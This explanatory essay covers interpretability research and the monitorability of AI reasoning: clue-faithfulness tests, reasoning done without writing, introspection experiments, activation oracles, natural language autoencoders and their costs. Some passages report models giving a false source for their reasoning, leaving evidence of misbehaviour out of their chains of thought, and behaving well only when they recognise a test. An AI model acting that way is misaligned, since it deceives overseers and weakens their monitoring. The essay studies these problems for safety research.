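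METR chose mathematics problems that the models got wrong in all ten attempts and added clues that revealed the answer. The problems had whole-number answers instead of multiple-choice options, so a lucky guess was very unlikely. The 131 clues ranged from simple statements to puzzles that took several steps to solve. METR measured a clue's difficulty by the probability the model gave to the right solution without any written reasoning. The three Anthropic clues that METR reused were trivial by this measure, each with a probability of at least 99 percent.

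METR examined 21,272 runs with clues that the models couldn't use without written steps. Only three runs plausibly contained neither the model's main steps nor a mention of the clue, and even those may have been labelling errors. This is strong evidence that difficult reasoning leaves traces in the text, but METR used a relaxed definition of faithfulness. Suppose the clue is that the answer is 7 + 8 × 2. A chain of thought that multiplies 8 by 2 and adds 7 counts as faithful, even if the model gives a false source for the numbers. When METR required an honest mention of the clue, the models often failed, even on complex clues.

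METR also had another model read the reasoning and judge whether the first model had used a clue. This detector caught 99.3 percent of the runs that had used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8 percent of those that had not. The reasoning therefore contained useful evidence even when it didn't mention using the clue. But if only one run in 1,000 used a clue, a detector with this error rate would raise about 38 false alarms for each real case. One group of runs also used problems the models could solve and the other used problems they couldn't, and this difference in difficulty may have made detection easier. METR also had to write a rather unnatural prompt because the models otherwise ignored many of the clues.

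### How much newer models can do without writing

METR's argument applies only to tasks that are too hard for a model to do without written steps, and models are becoming able to do harder tasks without them. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person. It estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, without writing any reasoning, has a 50 percent chance of correctly answering a question that takes a person about three minutes. That length of time has doubled roughly every year since 2019.

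*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's No-CoT Time Horizon* puts the newer model's time horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes. This estimate is much less certain, because Astra got nearly everything right on ten of the benchmarks and there weren't enough harder ones. The researchers compensated by adding ten imaginary benchmarks of longer tasks and assuming Astra would fail all of them. Without this assumption, their estimate was about two and a half hours, with no useful upper limit. One commenter argued that the assumption was unjustified and that Astra has no well-defined time horizon. The time horizon also varies widely between tasks, from about a minute and a half for sudoku to about 24 minutes for competition mathematics.

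The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reached a similar conclusion in December 2026. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than they expected. According to a Chinese news summary, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), Astra solved competition problems without written steps that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while earlier models had managed only those that would take about six. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they still struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often models leave content out this way in ordinary use.

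Work at OpenAI suggests that the trend will continue. An earlier paper, *Monitoring Monitorability*, found that longer chains of thought are generally more informative, and that reinforcement learning did not materially reduce how much they reveal. It also found that a smaller model that reasons at greater length can match a larger one and be easier to monitor, though it uses more computation. But in November 2026, Pachocki and colleagues reported in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that models that predict text better can also do more reasoning without writing it down. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can also give models more control over what they write. The researchers expect chains of thought to become less useful for monitoring as models become more capable. The news site The Stack quotes OpenAI's documentation as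 finding that Astra's reasoning is often shorter and leaves out evidence of misbehaviour.

A long chain of thought is a useful partial explanation of a model's answer to a hard question. But the more a model can do in a single pass, the less of its computation has to appear in the text.

### Asking a model about its own internal states

An explanation written after the answer can't have been part of the computation that produced the answer. It could still be accurate if the model has some access to its earlier internal activity. But the model may instead write what a person would probably say, as Claude seems to have done when it described adding 36 and 59 by carrying the 1.

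To check a model's reports about its internal states, researchers need to know what those states are, so they create one. They find a direction in the network's activity that represents a concept such as "bread" and add it while the model processes an unrelated conversation. They then ask the model whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about.

A model that always answered yes would detect every injection, so the researchers also ask when they haven't injected anything. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) defines the main measures as follows:

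- The detection rate is how often the model reports something unusual after an injection.
- The false-positive rate is how often it does so without one.
- The introspection rate is how often it both notices an injection and names the right concept.
- The forced identification rate is how often it names the right concept when the researchers have already written the start of its answer, saying that it noticed something.

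A detection rate counts as evidence of introspection only if it exceeds the false-positive rate. In tests of 500 concepts, the model detected 242 at least 32 percent of the time and the rest less often. A linear formula based on the injected vectors accounted for 44.4 percent of the variation in detection, so detection depends partly on which concept the researchers inject.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) compares several Claude models. The publicly released versions had essentially no false positives, and Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and identified the most injections. Some versions trained mainly to be helpful, with less emphasis on honesty and avoiding harm, had many false positives. Models without the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant reported injections no more often when one was present than when none was. The ability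 to detect injections seems to depend on that later training.

Models notice an injection more easily than they describe it. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) tested two openly available models, Qwen and Llama. Neither reported an injection when there was none, in 30 trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama, though with so few trials the real false-positive rates could still be as high as about 10 and 6 percent, respectively. The models often detected a real injection but named the wrong concept, commonly "apple". In the middle layers, an injection often raised the odds of "yes" over "no" by a factor of 10 to 1,000, but later layers suppressed much of this increase, so the models' answers revealed less evidence of the injection than the network contained.

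These experiments show that models have some access to their internal states, but far too little to explain an answer step by step. Even a model that always named the injected concept might still be unable to say how that concept led to a particular answer. An injection is also an unusual disturbance, so a model might notice it without being able to report on its ordinary processing.

### Models that read another model's activity

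Researchers can also train a language model to answer questions about internal activity that it receives as input. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, start with a copy of the model they want to study. They write a prompt that contains a question and some placeholder tokens, then add a vector from the original model at each placeholder:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

Here h is the oracle's vector at the placeholder, v is the vector from the original model, and the double bars denote length. If h has length 10 and v has length 200, the formula shrinks v to length 10 before adding it. Vectors from different layers therefore have a similar effect on the oracle.

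The oracle learns from about a million examples of three tasks:

1. Answer questions about the instructions given to the original model, such as what tone it is supposed to use.
2. Answer yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a film review is positive.
3. Predict up to 20 tokens that came before or after the ones the vectors represent.

Training took 10 hours of computing on one specialised chip for a model with 8 billion parameters, and 90 hours for one with 70 billion. Users can then ask the same oracle about any prompt.

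An oracle might answer correctly just by reconstructing the original prompt from the vectors and reading it, which researchers call text inversion. Karvonen and colleagues therefore tested the oracle on information that wasn't in the prompt. One test used models that other researchers had trained to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier interpretability method. In another test, the models had learned facts about 100 invented people, and the prompt contained only a person's name. The oracle gave the right fact about 14 percent of the time for the openly available models and 35 percent for Claude 3.5 Haiku. When asked directly, the openly available models themselves were right more than 80 percent of the time, though the name alone may not have brought all of those facts into their internal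 activity.

These scores are well above what the oracles could get by guessing, but most of the answers are still wrong. The oracles also state guesses confidently, because they weren't trained to express uncertainty. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp, 2026) compared five ways to estimate how much to trust an answer. The best was to list the possible answers and have the oracle score each one, which only works when the researcher knows what the possible answers are.

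Oracles can also miss concepts. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes fine-tuned oracles with blind spots for particular concepts, and distinguishes what a vector contains from what the oracle can put into words. A concept that an oracle doesn't mention may still be in the vector. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) tries to improve the method with better training conversations and vectors from several layers at once, but still finds that text inversion makes the results hard to evaluate.

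### Rebuilding the activity from its description

The training of an activation oracle requires questions with known answers, and nobody knows the right answers for most of what happens inside a model. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid this problem by training two models together. A verbalizer V turns a vector h into a short text z, and a reconstructor R tries to rebuild the vector from the text alone. Training makes the average error as small as possible:

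loss = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

The researchers report quality as the share of variation explained, which is 0 if the reconstructor always returns the average vector and 1 if it rebuilds every vector exactly. Both models first learn from summaries of the text, which gets them to 0.3 or 0.4, and further training raises this to between 0.6 and 0.8. The loss doesn't require the explanations to be readable or true. The researchers keep them readable with the initial training and a penalty for drifting too far from it.

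They tested the method on Claude Opus 4.6 with the couplet about a rabbit. At the line break after "grab it", the description already mentioned a rabbit. To test whether this affected the rhyme, they edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrot" to "cheese". They rebuilt a vector from each version and added the difference between the two to the model's activity. About half the time, the model then ended the line with "mouse" or "house". This is a patching experiment that edits words instead of features, and it is much better evidence than the description alone. The failures could mean that the plan is spread over several tokens, that it matters more at another layer, or that the reconstruction is too inaccurate.

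Descriptions can also be useful when they only suggest where to look. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model had inferred that the user's first language was Russian. The researchers then searched the training data and found faulty examples in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the replies.

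### Plausible descriptions with false details

Many details in these descriptions are wrong. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, checked the descriptions from four verbalizers that Anthropic had released for openly available models. Depending on the model, 76 to 93 percent of the claims contradicted the original text or had no support in it. Yet a judge given only the description picked the text's real continuation out of ten candidates at least 96 percent of the time.

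Training produces this combination because a false detail can still help the reconstructor. For a text that gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, the description included several wrong names, such as "Gellell" and "Ellzell", which presumably help to rebuild the vector because they resemble the real one. When Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three models, false claims and writing errors increased as reconstruction improved. Some claims that the text doesn't support may still be true of the model's internal state. For example, the model may be planning to write "rabbit" before the word appears in the text.

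Lek and colleagues also found that the loss ignores some useful information. Suppose a vector is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. The description "horizontal" rules out two of these, but left and right average to zero, so the reconstructor's expected error is no lower. Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the vector and has it remove the noise using the description. The description "horizontal" then reduces the error. On three models, Flow-NLA kept most of the gain in useful information and limited the growth of false claims, but did not eliminate them.

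Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise readers to trust general themes more than details, and to give more weight to claims that recur at neighbouring tokens. But a verbalizer can also get a theme right by guessing. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) points out that the verbalizer starts from the same base model as the model it describes, so the two share many assumptions. A verbalizer that detects a poem about carrots might guess "rabbit" without finding any plan in the vector. To rule this out, researchers need an intervention such as the edit from "rabbit" to "mouse".

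A description that passes this test still covers only one vector, at one layer and one token. It doesn't include which earlier vectors produced that one.

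## Measured costs and the dispute over aiming for full understanding

A model can easily write a description of the computation, but the description may be wrong. Tracing the computation takes much more work because researchers have to train tools such as transcoders for each model, run further computations for each output they want to explain, and then interpret the results. All the methods with published figures for the resources they require leave part of what produced an output unexplained, so those figures are for partial explanations.

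### Training the tools

Ameisen and colleagues built their cross-layer transcoders for Anthropic's own models, but they also estimated what it would take to train them for Google's open Gemma 2 models:

| Model | Features | Training tokens | Operations | Time on one H100 chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2 million | 1 billion | 3.8 × 10²⁰ | 210 hours |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5 million | 3 billion | 6.9 × 10²¹ | 3,844 hours |

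The times are estimates for the chip running at half its top speed. The second run needs 18 times as much computation as the first because its model is larger and its transcoder has more features and trains on more text. At an assumed rental price of $3 an hour, the second run would still cost only about $11,500.

Google DeepMind has released a much larger set of tools for the same models. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes more than 400 sparse autoencoders, which cover three locations in every layer of the two smaller Gemma 2 models and a few layers of the largest. Training them took over 20 percent of the computation used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Google DeepMind (2024) also estimated that it took about 15 percent of the computation used to train Gemma 2 9B.

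Training GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³ operations, so these percentages imply roughly 6 × 10²² for the autoencoders and 4 × 10²³ for Gemma 2 9B. By the same figures, the single transcoder in the table would take less than 2 percent of the computation used to train its model. The Google project took more partly because it trained many autoencoders for the same locations, with different numbers of features and levels of sparsity.

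Storage is another large expense, because an autoencoder learns from recordings of the model's internal activity. At a typical location in Gemma 2 9B, each token gives a vector of 3,584 numbers at 4 bytes each, so 8 billion tokens take up about 115 terabytes. That is some 6,000 times the size of the model's weights, which take up about 18 gigabytes. The whole project stored about 20 pebibytes, or 22,500 terabytes. Lieberum and colleagues calculated that keeping the recordings for 10 to 100 days was still typically at least ten times cheaper than running the model again to regenerate them.

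*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) extended the tools to the Gemma 3 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters. According to Google DeepMind (2025), the project stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained over a trillion parameters, about 37 times as many as the largest Gemma 3 model has.

Cross-layer transcoders need a lot of compute and memory in deep models because a feature can write to its own layer and every later one. A model with L layers needs L(L + 1)/2 decoder tables, which is 351 for 26 layers and 3,240 for 80. Most features are inactive on any given token, and software that skips them can make computation grow roughly in proportion to the number of layers, but the parameter count still grows with the square of that number. McDougall and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters.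 For the others, they trained single-layer transcoders and a related tool that covers four selected layers.

### The price of finding every feature

All of these tools find only some of a model's features. In 2024, Anthropic extended sparse autoencoders from a very simple model to its commercial ones. DailyAI quotes the company's researchers as saying they were likely "orders of magnitude short" of finding all the features. They expected that finding them all, in every layer, would take much more computation than training the model had.

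In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that over 30 million features were found in Claude 3 Sonnet. He believes even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more. Finding 30 times as many features with the same method and amount of training text would take about 30 times as much computation.

Since 2024, training has become more efficient, and newer tools cover whole models, whereas earlier work on large models usually covered one layer. Researchers have built useful but incomplete dictionaries, and they have not found a way to get every feature with little computation. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features and a reconstruction error of over 20 percent. The estimate of less than 2 percent of training computation is for an incomplete dictionary of this kind, so it doesn't contradict Anthropic's statement.

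### Patching every connection, or estimating the effects

The most direct way to find the important connections in a network is to patch them one at a time and rerun the network after each change. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads and 12 MLPs, and each receives input from all the parts before it. If we count a head's query, key and value inputs separately, there are 32,491 connections. Testing them all on one prompt takes 32,491 forward passes. Testing every pair, to find connections that back each other up, would take over 500 million.

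A much cheaper method estimates all the effects at once. Training uses a procedure called a backward pass to work out how a small change to each weight would affect the output. The same procedure can give the slope for each internal value, meaning how fast the logit difference changes as that value changes. The estimate for a swap is then

estimated effect = (new value − old value) × slope

Suppose a swap lowers a head's output from 6 to 2, and the slope at 6 is 0.5. The estimated effect is −4 × 0.5 = −2. But if later parts of the network don't respond to changes below 4, the real effect is only −1. A variant called integrated gradients averages the slope over the range between the two values. Here the slope is 0.5 between 6 and 4 and 0 between 4 and 2, so the average is 0.25 and the estimate is −4 × 0.25 = −1, which is correct.

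Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, count two forward passes and one backward pass per prompt for EAP-ig, a leading method of this kind. A backward pass that doesn't adjust the weights takes about as much computation as a forward pass, so the total is about three forward passes instead of 32,491. Averaging the slope over more points takes more computation.

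Their own method, CircuitLasso, takes one forward pass per prompt. It records the activity of the network's parts on many prompts in a table X, then looks for a table of connection strengths A that makes this sum as small as possible:

‖X − AᵀX‖² + λ Σ |Aᵢⱼ|

The first term is the error in predicting each part's activity from that of earlier parts. The second term penalises connections, so weak ones drop to zero. Solving this takes extra computation, which grows roughly with the square of the number of locations, so CircuitLasso does not always need the least computation.

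On 17 benchmark tasks with known circuits, CircuitLasso took an average of 16.3 seconds, compared with 49.1 for EAP-ig and 33.7 for EAP, the version without averaging. Its circuits differed from the correct ones by 3.16 connections on average, compared with 2.98 for EAP-ig and 3.61 for EAP. Most of its errors were missing connections. CircuitLasso took 107 seconds to choose features in Gemma 2 9B, compared with 908 for a method based on patching.

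CircuitLasso needs less computation partly because it normally gives one circuit for a whole task, not for a single output. It also relies on correlations, since it doesn't change anything inside the network. In GPT-2 small, it linked a feature for words ending in "-self" to one for hunger and thirst. Yin and colleagues consider this link spurious and suspect that it comes from sentences in the data that happen to contain both.

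### One trace as a multiple of one forward pass

An attribution graph does explain a single output, but it takes about one backward pass for every active feature. Take a ten-token prompt, about the length of the one about Dallas, and run it on Gemma 2 9B with a transcoder that has about a hundred active features per token:

- The prompt has 10 × 100 = 1,000 active features.
- The graph takes about 1,000 backward passes.
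- Each takes at most about as much computation as a forward pass, so the graph takes up to about 1,000 forward passes.

Explaining the output with this method can therefore take up to a thousand times as much computation as producing it. The real figure is probably lower, because these backward passes skip the MLPs and researchers can leave out features with little influence. Ameisen and colleagues describe how the program can start at the output and work through the most influential features first.

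A thousand forward passes on a short prompt is still very little computation. A forward pass on ten tokens takes about 1.8 × 10¹¹ operations, so the graph takes about 1.8 × 10¹⁴. An H100 running at half its top speed could do that in less than half a second, although existing software takes seconds or minutes.

Training the transcoder takes far more computation, as much as about 38 billion forward passes on this prompt. The same amount could produce graphs for some 38 million such prompts, so training accounts for nearly all the computation unless researchers trace a very large number of outputs.

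Longer texts take much more computation to trace. A prompt a hundred times as long has a hundred times as many active features, and each backward pass has to cover a hundred times as many tokens. A complete graph therefore takes about 10,000 times as much computation, and it still explains only one token of the answer.

### Hours of human and AI work

Interpreting a graph takes much longer than computing it. In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic needed a few hours to understand the circuits they found, even for prompts of only tens of words. At two hours per graph and one graph per token, explaining a 500-token answer would take 1,000 hours, or about half a working year. The total might be lower, since many of the graphs would probably involve the same mechanisms.

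People can't label features by hand at this scale. At one minute each, 30 million features would take about 250 years of full-time work. Researchers therefore have language models write the labels. McDougall and colleagues also use a language model to test them:

1. A model reads passages that activate a feature and passages that don't, and writes an explanation of the difference.
2. A model receives the explanation and a shuffled list of passages, and has to pick out the ones that activate the feature.

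Features that are active less often tended to score slightly better. A high score is evidence that the label predicts when a feature is active, but not that it describes what the feature does in the network. The test also depends on which passages are used, so a language model that reads only ordinary text could repeat the mistake Lindsey and colleagues made with the "6 and 9" addition feature.

Grouping similar features, which Ameisen and colleagues did by hand, is also partly automated now. One pipeline for Gemma 2 2B generates short test prompts about concepts such as "Dallas" and "capital", then groups features by how they respond. On five prompts, the grouped graphs had average scores of 0.54 for replacement and 0.83 for completeness, compared with 0.70 and 0.90 for the original graphs. These scores measure how much of the influence the chosen features cover, not whether their labels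 are right. The pipeline failed on a French prompt until its developer added French test prompts.

Automation has greatly reduced the work of producing explanations, but much of the work of checking them remains. Some researchers now give whole investigations to AI agents. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), a post by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, counts this among the field's recent successes. The accuracy of such agents is hard to measure, because an agent may remember a circuit that is already public, as GPT-5 seems to have done with the indirect-object circuit, and there is no answer to compare with when the correct circuit is unknown. Natural language autoencoders save even more labour, but many of the details in their descriptions are wrong.

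### Amodei's argument for a race

Amodei thinks the effort is urgent because developers can't learn everything they need to know from a model's behaviour. If a model has learned to deceive people, asking it about its intentions would be as unreliable as asking people whether they are terrorists, so developers would need evidence from inside the model.

In an April 2025 essay, Amodei expected that a reliable "MRI for AI" would take 5 to 10 years, but that extremely capable AI systems might arrive as early as 2026 or 2027. He therefore described a race between interpretability and model intelligence. Anthropic aimed to be able to reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

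Amodei cites an experiment as evidence of progress. One team deliberately gave a model a flaw, and other teams tried to find it. Several succeeded, and some of them made good use of interpretability tools. This suggests the tools can help, but not that they are always necessary.

Anthropic's goal is also much less demanding than fully explaining every output. A scan could detect that a model is being deceptive without tracing how it chose each word. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, use this point against Amodei's MRI comparison, since an MRI can show which areas of the brain are involved in a task but can't follow a thought from neuron to neuron. They think interpretability should likewise study large patterns of activity instead of individual mechanisms.

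### Terabytes of weights and a paragraph of explanation

In AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that researchers want a description of a huge model to be both detailed and short enough for a person to grasp, and that these aims are incompatible. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while a paragraph takes up less than a kilobyte, about a billion times less. They suggest that if a paragraph could capture what the model does, it should be possible to build a far smaller model that works just as well. They compare AI models to the weather, which meteorologists predict without following every molecule.

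Their strongest argument is that a short description keeps the general patterns but drops the rare cases. Much of a model's complexity exists to handle cases that no simple rule covers, and the dangerous failures often occur in these cases.

The argument about size, like Lillicrap and Kording's, is convincing for short global explanations but much weaker for local ones, because nobody could use a local explanation to build a smaller model. The argument about exceptions applies to local explanations too, since error nodes dominated the graph for the scrambled request that Claude refused. But a short explanation can sometimes predict exceptions. Gao and colleagues used their description of a bracket-counting circuit to predict that the model would fail on long nested lists.

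Hendrycks and Hiscott also base their argument on the field's past results. Some methods for highlighting the parts of an image that influenced a network's decision gave nearly the same result after researchers replaced layers of the network with random values. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months identifying the parts of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, that were involved in one task. Those parts performed worse when the task's format changed slightly.

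*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* disputes the claim that the field has achieved little. In 2013, for example, Zeiler and Fergus used a new attribution method to find the best classifier at the time for the ImageNet photographs. The discovery of induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, later led to better designs for another type of language model. These results are good reasons to continue interpretability research, but in both cases a partial understanding was enough.

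### Judging partial methods by their results

Neel Nanda, who led the study of clock arithmetic, now leads a team at Google DeepMind that no longer aims for complete explanations. Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, reports that Nanda considers the field's most ambitious vision "probably dead".

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives the team's reasons. Dictionaries of features have a large error that shows "no signs of going away". Networks repair themselves when researchers remove a part, which makes experiments hard to interpret. Modern models also write long chains of thought, use tools and hold long conversations, and most existing methods can't handle these well.

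The team recommends choosing a practical goal, finding a task that measures progress towards it, and trying the simplest methods first. Its main example comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour in the company's existing tests had unexpectedly fallen to zero, because the model had become much better at recognising when it was being tested, and it behaved well when it did. Researchers found a direction in the model's internal activity associated with being tested and subtracted it while the model ran. The misaligned behaviour then appeared about 8 percent of the time.

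The best results came from a direction calculated from a single pair of contrasting prompts, which takes about two forward passes. Sparse autoencoders, which take far more compute to train, did no better. This is strong evidence that a useful intervention doesn't always require a full explanation. But the post acknowledges that it is hard to confirm that such a change removes awareness of the test without side effects. The intervention itself could have caused some of the 8 percent.

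The team also regrets how it studied sparse autoencoders in 2024. It spent much of its effort reducing reconstruction error without knowing how small the error had to be for the tools to be useful. It had predicted that simple detectors built from a few features would work better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. The autoencoders were useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for, such as a model's hidden goal, which may explain why Google DeepMind still released a large new set of them in December 2025.

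One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objects that requiring research to pay off within about ten years discourages fundamental science, citing Newton and Darwin, who could not have predicted how their theories would change the world. Another commenter replies that most progress comes from gradual improvements. The team accepts that deep curiosity-driven work can succeed, but wants researchers to test the resulting insights by making predictions.

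A later forum post, *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, argues that methods for examining a model's internals take extra work, yet pragmatic researchers compare them with methods that use only its inputs and outputs. The research that continues is then whatever wins that comparison, even if it adds nothing to understanding. This is a reasonable criticism of judging the whole field by immediate usefulness, but it applies less well to tasks that directly test understanding, such as predicting which small change to a prompt will stop a model from deceiving people. The Google DeepMind team recommends these tasks too.

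### Gao's defence of the ambitious aim

Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's work on sparse models, defends the aim of full understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Gao compares partial methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. Each test gives a little information, and the results together can be misleading. Complete access to the program's workings can reveal several wrong assumptions at once. This would matter most when two explanations, such as honesty and scheming, predict the same behaviour from a model.

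Gao also argues that understanding stays useful for longer than tricks that happen to work, because someone who knows why a safety method works is more likely to know when it will fail on a future model. A commenter adds that partial methods may become less reliable with use. If developers train a model to avoid whatever a detector flags, the training may remove the signal the detector relies on without changing the model's behaviour.

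Gao says that progress towards full understanding is measurable. The indirect-object circuit from 2022 had over two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, more than 1,600 channels in total. In sparse models, about half a dozen channels and neurons can explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity. Gao acknowledges that the comparison is somewhat harder because the team built new, more interpretable models instead of explaining existing ones, but doesn't think this completely invalidates it. However, every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest tests Gao's team can devise, which leaves plenty of room to measure improvement but means that no method is yet close to a complete explanation.

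Another commenter gives the strongest reply, arguing that no person can hold all the detail of a large model in mind. Even someone with unlimited time to answer one question would have to rule out hidden structure elsewhere in the model that would make the answer wrong. The commenter asks why settling for answers that are only probably right shouldn't be called pragmatic interpretability.

Gao agrees that full understanding might be impossible, and the commenter thinks most of the ambitious projects are worth pursuing. The Google DeepMind team likewise describes ambitious work as "one bet among several". In practice, they disagree mainly about how much effort to put into it and whether to judge it by its usefulness on current tasks or by how faithful its explanations are.

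### New reasons for optimism in 2026

If Cammarata is right that researchers can now understand most neurons, explaining a model could take much less work, because they would not have to train a transcoder and would have fewer parts to label. A model with the dimensions of Llama 3 70B has about 2.3 million neurons. At a minute each, one person working full time would need about 19 years to label them, compared with 250 years for 30 million features.

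The director of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) is also optimistic that very large models can be explained in principle. ARC would accept explanations that only a computer can use, which would avoid the commenter's objection about human memory, but Gao's researchers couldn't read those explanations.
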